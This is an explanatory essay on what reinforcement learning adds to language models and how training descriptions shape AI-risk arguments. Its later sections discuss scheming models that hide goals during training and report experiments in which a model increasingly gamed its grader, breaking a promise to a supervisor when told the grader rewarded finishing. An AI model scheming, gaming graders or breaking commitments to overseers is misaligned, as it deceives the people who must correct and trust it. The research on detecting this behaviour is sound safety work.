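If a model can learn only from successes it reaches by chance, reinforcement learning may just make its existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

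Suppose a model solves each of two test problems, A and B, 2 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on A to 80 per cent and lowers its success rate on B to 0.01 per cent.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 2% | 80% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average, one attempt | 2% | 40% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.4% | 51% |

After training, the model is 20 times as good in one attempt but about half as good in 256. This can happen because a few lucky early successes on A lead to more, while most groups of answers to B contain none. Updates from A can then make B's rare solution even rarer.

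Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in a model with 7 billion weights. The figures are percentages of competition-style maths problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
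| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Of 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the original model solved 23 at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues also read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved and found sound reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain its success.

They also tested a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model. It did better than the original model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. So plain function fitting on the stronger model's data added solutions that the model's own exploration had not added.

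But a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts any model would solve everything. Whether an ability is "already in the model" therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. On long tasks, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate. If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes more than one time in three. A test with 256 attempts would probably make the task look like a new ability, although the model could already do each step most of the time.

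### When new abilities appear

The ProRL project (2025) was a response to the sceptics that used much longer training. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), it extended what a model could solve on tasks where the original did poorly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters. *BroRL* (2025) reports that a later ProRL model stopped improving after 3,000 steps, but improved again when each problem got 512 attempts per step. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 3 per cent of the time, and a group of 512 about 64 per cent.

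Sun and colleagues produced a clearer case. They adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. They invented a new programming language for it so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, as expected when every reward is zero.

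Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when almost no program passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent on puzzles outside the training set. Partial credit had let the search improve gradually, which hidden parities don't allow. In their wider experiments, the trained models still struggled with problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

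A controlled experiment suggests why studies disagree. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a small model on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what it had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on the first attempt but not the share of problems it solved within 128 attempts. When they applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, the share of longer problems it solved within 128 attempts also rose, by up to 42 percentage points. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve only if the training problems are hard but not impossible for the model.

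Reinforcement learning may also work only if the model has already learned some of what the task requires. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems learned to solve longer chains, but one that had learned only the separate skills didn't improve at all. The paper also cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, fitted the model to a teacher's solutions, and then ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

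### What ordinary training changes

Released models mostly seem to gain reliability from reinforcement learning. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 of them, including a ProRL model, with the models they started from. All the starting models could already write out long reasoning. Yang divided each gain into finishing before the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5 per cent of these successes held up. The ProRL model's gain on physics at its training limit came entirely from finishing in time. Yang didn't test the letter puzzles, so these results don't contradict ProRL's claim about them.

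Reinforcement learning can also leave most of a model's token choices unchanged. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let the original model write answers to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The substitutions affected about 4 per cent of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent.

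In 256 attempts, the mixture of models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, and the trained model solved 61.4 per cent. The trained model had evidently learned useful decisions but lost some variety, and the mixture kept much of what was learned and much of the variety. The mixture needed more computation because both models had to run for every token.

Standard reinforcement learning on familiar maths mainly makes solutions the model can already find more likely. It can add new ones when partial credit, well-chosen problems or a teacher provides successes to learn from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the stage of training also matters. Applying reinforcement learning to a model partway through pretraining improved its chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts as well as in one.

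### AlphaZero fits a network to its own search

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, started from random weights and became stronger than any human player. It had no pretrained model to limit it, and a tree search gave it better training examples than its network could produce alone.

As in AlphaGo, the network's estimates of the best moves and the likely winner guide the tree search. The search also uses the game's rules to compute the exact position each move leads to. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The search tries A, finds a strong reply for the opponent, and turns mostly to B. Of 100 visits, 10 go to A, 75 to B and 15 to C. Training then fits the network's move probabilities to 10, 75 and 15 per cent, and its estimate of the winner to the game's actual result.

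AlphaZero's search can find that a move is good even when the network rated it poorly. Fitting the network to the search's results then stores that finding in the weights, so in the next game the search starts from better guesses and can look further along good lines. The policy gradient can only reweight answers that the model sampled.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) measured how much search added to the playing strength of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, playing the move it ranked highest, had a rating of 3,055. By the standard Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would expect to win about one game in 200,000. Search added less, 566 points, in Ruoss and colleagues' tests of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

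Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as the full 2015 program that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui. The network had been fitted to the results of earlier searches, so it could recognize many good moves without searching, much as a chess master recognizes patterns. The method depends on exact rules and a clear winner, so it suits board games better than essay writing.

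### AlphaEvolve searches with a model that stays fixed

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, the search takes place after training. A person supplies a starting program and a scorer, which runs each candidate program and rates the result. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes. The scorer tests the new versions, the system keeps the promising ones, and the cycle repeats. The language model's weights don't change, so all the progress is in the stored programs.

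One of its results was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, based on an algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969, took 49.

AlphaEvolve replaces the random changes of older evolutionary programs with a fitted model's proposals, which are far more likely to make sense. Because a scorer checks the proposals, the system can find and build on an improvement even if only one proposal in a thousand is better. Getting at least one success in many attempts therefore matters more than succeeding in a single attempt. Reinforcement learning that narrows the range of a model's proposals could make the model less useful for this kind of search.

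### Two mathematical results from 2026

People who regard neural networks as curve fitters often also claim that networks can only recombine what was in their training data. Two counterexamples to well-known conjectures test this claim.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup> for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n<sup>0.014</sup> reaches 2 only at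 about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> points, but it eventually outgrows the scaled grid's factor of n<sup>C/log log n</sup>.

The grid is related to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances, and used established theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and gave a simpler and somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

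*AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America, says that mathematicians had already explored the ideas in the proof, and that the model contributed by assuming Erdős was wrong and persisting until known methods produced a counterexample. The number theorist Arul Shankar instead credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". The proof is compatible with both descriptions. It refutes the claim that models only recombine existing ideas if recombining means staying close to the training examples. But if recombining includes joining two distant fields in a way that experts had missed for 80 years, then most human mathematics is recombination too, and the claim no longer tells us much about a system's limits.

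OpenAI says that it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or surround it with software that searches through proof strategies, so the setup was different from AlphaEvolve's. But the model reasoned at length in writing, where it could try ideas and abandon them. OpenAI published only an abridged version of that reasoning. Without the full text and the number of attempts, we can't tell how much of the work was search.

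The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps that turn several numbers into equally many new ones. With one number, a polynomial whose slope is constant and not zero is a straight line, so we can always work back from the output to the input. With more numbers, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope. If it is constant and not zero, we can reverse the map near any point. The conjecture was that we can then reverse the whole map.

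In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, found with the company's model Claude Fable. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third coordinate of the output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second input is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

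Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a determinant for polynomials of this size could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore considered it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. In the counterexample, every coefficient is a whole number between −12 and 12, and only 16 of the 360 are not zero. Even a search limited to maps with both properties would have more than 10<sup>49</sup> candidates.

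Tao also gives a construction that makes the map less surprising. We can write the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, one for each choice of linear factor, so multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic sends three different inputs to the same output and can't be reversed globally. But if we fix how the factors are scaled, it can be reversed near each of these inputs, because the root of the linear factor stays distinct from the other two when the cubic changes slightly. The remaining work is to reduce the problem to three numbers, and Tao still finds one step of that reduction surprising.

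A search among constructions of this kind would be far smaller than a search among coefficients. But mathematicians worked out the explanation afterwards, and the model may have found the map differently. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with "work leading to the map". That wording doesn't show whether Fable found the map by reasoning or by testing many candidates from a narrow family.

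## What does the choice of description change in arguments about AI risk?

Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand, however the model found it. We have no similar check for what a model will do in new situations, so arguments about AI risk often depend on a view of what kind of process training is. People who describe training as a search tend to ask which of many possible minds it will find, while those who describe it as fitting tend to ask which examples the engineers used.

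### Training as selection among minds

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a list of reasons for expecting this. One is that even a network trained hard on an exact loss need not represent that loss internally or keep pursuing it in new surroundings. His main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, yet people don't explicitly try to do that. They like sweet food and sex, which used to help spread their genes, and they now make artificial sweeteners and contraceptives.

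The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a particularly bad outcome in a 2023 report on "schemers", systems that behave well in training because they want to gain power later. One reason to expect schemers is a counting argument:

1. Training finds a system that behaves well on the training tasks.
2. Systems with many different goals would behave well on those tasks. A system that wanted what its developers want would do so sincerely, and a schemer would do so to stop training from changing its goals.
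3. Very few of these goals are the intended one.
4. Unless something steers training towards the intended goal, it will probably find another.

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Carlsmith distinguished two versions. The strict version treats the possible goals as about equally likely. The hazy version, to which Carlsmith gave more weight, treats the many ways to be a schemer only as a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously.

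### A loss is not a goal

In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis agrees with Yudkowsky that training doesn't put a copy of the loss inside the network, but asks why anyone would expect or want it to. When we fit a line to three points, the squared errors determine how the line depends on the points. The equation of the finished line, y = 1.5x + 1/3, doesn't contain the squared errors, and nobody considers the line a failed attempt to make one that wants small errors. Davis quotes the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compared the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

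In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily value reward for its own sake. In the policy gradient, the reward multiplies an update that makes the agent's last action more or less likely. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes the network without being something the network aims at. Suppose a drug would give an agent a very high reward, but the agent never took it during training. No update strengthened the habit of taking the drug, so we have no particular reason to expect the agent to want it later, even if the agent knows about the reward.

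Several people who replied to Davis accepted most of this but didn't find it reassuring. One commenter pointed out that "function approximator" leaves out how the network computes the function. Looking ahead is so useful in chess that adjusting a function until it plays strongly may well produce one that looks ahead. The Sokoban network shows that this can happen. Another commenter objected to the word "just" in "just a function". Every program that turns inputs into outputs computes a function, including programs that plan, so calling a network a function doesn't rule out planning.

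Davis also says that a fitted function could contain an agent, but the default guess in Davis's account is that the danger will come from people who deliberately build agents with fitted functions as parts, as AlphaGo's designers did to play the board game Go.

Another reply is that a network with the lowest possible loss would behave on its training data exactly like an agent that wanted to minimise that loss. We can therefore sensibly ask whether a network has adopted minimising the loss as its goal, even if nothing inside it represents squared errors. But the equivalence holds only on the training data, and two networks that both reach the lowest possible loss there can behave differently on other inputs.

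### Counting would also predict that networks can't generalise

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning gives the wrong answer about ordinary machine learning. Suppose a network learns a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 1,024 lists of ten bits, and it trains on 900 of them. That leaves 2<sup>124</sup> functions that fit the training data perfectly. Fewer than one in 10<sup>20</sup> of these get even 90 per cent of the remaining lists right. If training were equally likely to produce any of the 2<sup>124</sup>, networks would almost never generalise, but they often do.

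The number of candidates therefore doesn't determine the odds. In the 27-setting neuron, for example, nearly all the settings that fitted the data gave the same function. The volume hypothesis predicts the outcome of training by counting weight settings instead of functions, and gradient descent adds its own bias. Nobody knows how to count goals by weight settings or by functions. This is a serious problem for the strict version of the counting argument, which needs the goals to be about equally likely.

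The comparison with generalisation is limited because engineers can detect a network's failure to generalise from its mistakes on held-back examples, whereas a schemer would answer those examples correctly. The good test results of ordinary networks are evidence that training doesn't pick functions evenly, but they don't show whether a system that passes every test does so sincerely. Engineers also had decades to find designs and training methods that generalise, with a test score to guide them, and they have no equally reliable score for motives.

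A simplicity bias doesn't by itself ensure that training produces the intended goal, because that goal would have to be simpler than its rivals in whatever sense gradient descent favours. Program length doesn't measure this kind of simplicity, since parity has a very short program but gradient descent can't learn it on large subsets of the input bits. A commenter on Davis's essay concluded from this that if a model some day caused a catastrophe, we couldn't object that theory had ruled it out, and could only say that power-seeking must have been simpler after all.

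The hazy version of the counting argument still holds despite these objections, but only as a claim that we don't know which goals training favours. That is a reason to investigate, though we can't get a probability from the argument until someone has done so.

### How far does the evolution analogy go?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relied on the evolution analogy again in a 2025 book. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises them for offering it in place of a theory that data could refute. The analogy does give a reason for caution, since evolution is a real case in which selection by a simple criterion produced creatures with other aims. Whether that reason applies to AI depends on how closely neural networks resemble that case.

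Evolution strategies and gradient descent with added noise can give nearly identical training runs, so the update rule does not make natural selection a poor analogy for gradient descent. A larger difference is that natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then does most of its learning during a lifetime, while gradient descent sets the network's weights directly.

Language model training also differs from human evolution. As *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* points out, language models learn early in training from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone tries to shape their motives. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so selection could not have made them care about genes as such. Developers can at least try to attach a model's motives to a concept it already has. But a model can understand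 honesty without being honest, and the same writing also teaches it what graders and rewards are.

### Fraud without a hidden agent

Davis gives an example of a dangerous system that works as its fit would suggest. In the example, a company copies AlphaZero's design. A fitted function estimates how much each possible action would add to a bank account, and a search uses the estimates to choose what to do. The search tries many actions, some of them fraudulent.

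Suppose an honest sale adds 100 dollars to the account and a forged invoice adds 10,000. The function learns from these results to value a forged invoice a hundred times as highly as an honest sale. Because it generalises well, it also gives high estimates to similar frauds that the system hasn't tried, and the search chooses more of them. This happens because the company wanted honest profit but fitted the function to the account balance, not because the fit is faulty or the function contains a secret goal. Leaving the frauds out of the examples would solve the problem, but someone would have to identify them first, because the system measures only the balance.

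Davis suggests that more careful designs could fit functions to processes people already trust, and search only as hard as the function's representation of value can support. Davis does not promise that such designs would outcompete less careful systems, which might be more powerful because they search harder.

The fraud example and the counting argument both predict harm but share few premises. The next table lists the main premises of each.

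| Premise | Where it is used | Does it depend on the description? |
|---|---|---|
| Many functions fit the training data | Counting argument | No |
| Training picks evenly among the candidates | Strict counting argument | Yes. It would suit a blind search over functions, but not gradient descent |
| The trained network has goals of its own | Evolution analogy, counting argument | "Selection among minds" assumes it, and "fitting" leaves it open |
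| Training doesn't copy the loss into the network | Yudkowsky, Davis | No |
| Behaviour on new inputs follows the pattern in the examples | The fitting reply | Yes. A fitted curve does this near its data, and may not elsewhere |
| Optimising hard for the wrong measure does harm | Davis's fraud example | No |

The description also affects which precautions look useful. If the fraud example is typical, engineers should mainly inspect what they measure and which training examples they use. If hidden goals are the main danger, then even with clean data and a sensible measure, engineers need to look inside the network or test it in situations where good and bad motives lead to different actions.

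### Motives as summaries of behaviour

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris keep the idea of selection but don't treat every possibility as equally likely. They consider what they call cognitive patterns, ranging from a rule about closing brackets to a long-term ambition. A pattern becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that causes training to reinforce it. The result also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with, which is a form of inductive bias. They use "motivation" to predict a model's outputs from its inputs, without claiming that the model contains anything structured like a motive.

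Davis could accept nearly all of this. It lets researchers investigate how well each pattern scores and how likely the model was to use it before training, instead of asking how many goals exist. But high scores alone don't distinguish a model that wants reward from one with a collection of useful habits or a schemer with some distant goal, because all three can score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that models could have several other motives close to wanting reward, with different risks.

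A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that AI systems that behave nearly identically in training can behave radically differently after release, depending on the motives behind their behaviour in training. It also says that the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when an AI system reflects on its motives and revises them.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

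In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when they moved the coin. Whether we describe training as function fitting or as search, the diagnosis is that the training levels didn't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". The remedy is also the same under both descriptions, which is to vary the coin's position during training.

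This remedy may not work on a model that aims to earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. If the model works out that the grader rewards getting the coin, it will get the coin wherever the engineers put it. It then earns full reward on both the old levels and the new ones, so training has nothing to correct.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these motives apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they changed the beliefs:

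1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another.
3. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of using the first style from the first copy's rate.

If the first copy uses the style in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the users would have a negative gap. Telling a single copy what the grader likes would be less informative. The model might infer that users like the same thing, or might use the style only because the documents mentioned it so often, according to the researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

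Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs of those other authorities changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

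Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The next table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

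The late model's 9 per cent would look excellent in an ordinary honesty test, but it depended on what the model believed about the grader. To check the method, the researchers also measured a different model and a version of it that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

These results challenge only part of Turner's argument. Reward still works as Turner described, by strengthening whatever the model did, and in this run that seems to have included acting on beliefs about the grader. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, so it doesn't refute the claim that agents won't value reward intrinsically.

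The fitting description can also accommodate the results. The engineers wanted the model to follow users' and developers' intentions but fitted it to a grader's judgements, which is the same kind of mistake as fitting a function to a bank balance. However, someone who inspected only the training tasks would have had trouble predicting that a few invented documents could raise the rate of promise-breaking from 9 to 87 per cent. Asking what the model believes and how it acts on that belief helps to predict this.

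The finding may not hold for every model. The strength of the trend in o3 varied from test to test, and OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project from a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so we can't tell which difference matters. The result is still evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

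### Why varied training might favour it

Differences in how varied the training tasks are could matter. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates and can rely on either a separate trick for each task or a general habit of working out what the grader checks. Practising a trick helps only with its own task, but practising the habit on one task also helps with every other task, by a tenth as much.

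| Training | Practice behind each trick | Practice behind the general habit, on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1,000 updates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 tasks, 10 updates each | 10 | 10 + 99 × 10 × 0.1 = 109 |

The two get equal practice with one task, but with 100 tasks the general habit gets about eleven times as much. So a habit that starts out rare can still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough. A more detailed simulation in the essay gives the same result. The rarer the habit before training, the more varied the tasks have to be.

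The essay's author warns against taking the simulation's details seriously. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is thinking about its grader. Readers also objected that thinking about the grader takes effort, and that if it works only when the model already has the skills for each task, training might just strengthen those skills. Arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should spread any strategy that transfers well, so the prediction about reward-seeking depends on how much a model gains by thinking about its grader once it can already do the work. The author proposes measuring this gain in small, purpose-built models, where experimenters can control it, before looking for it in the largest training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of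 RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for such measurements. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups.
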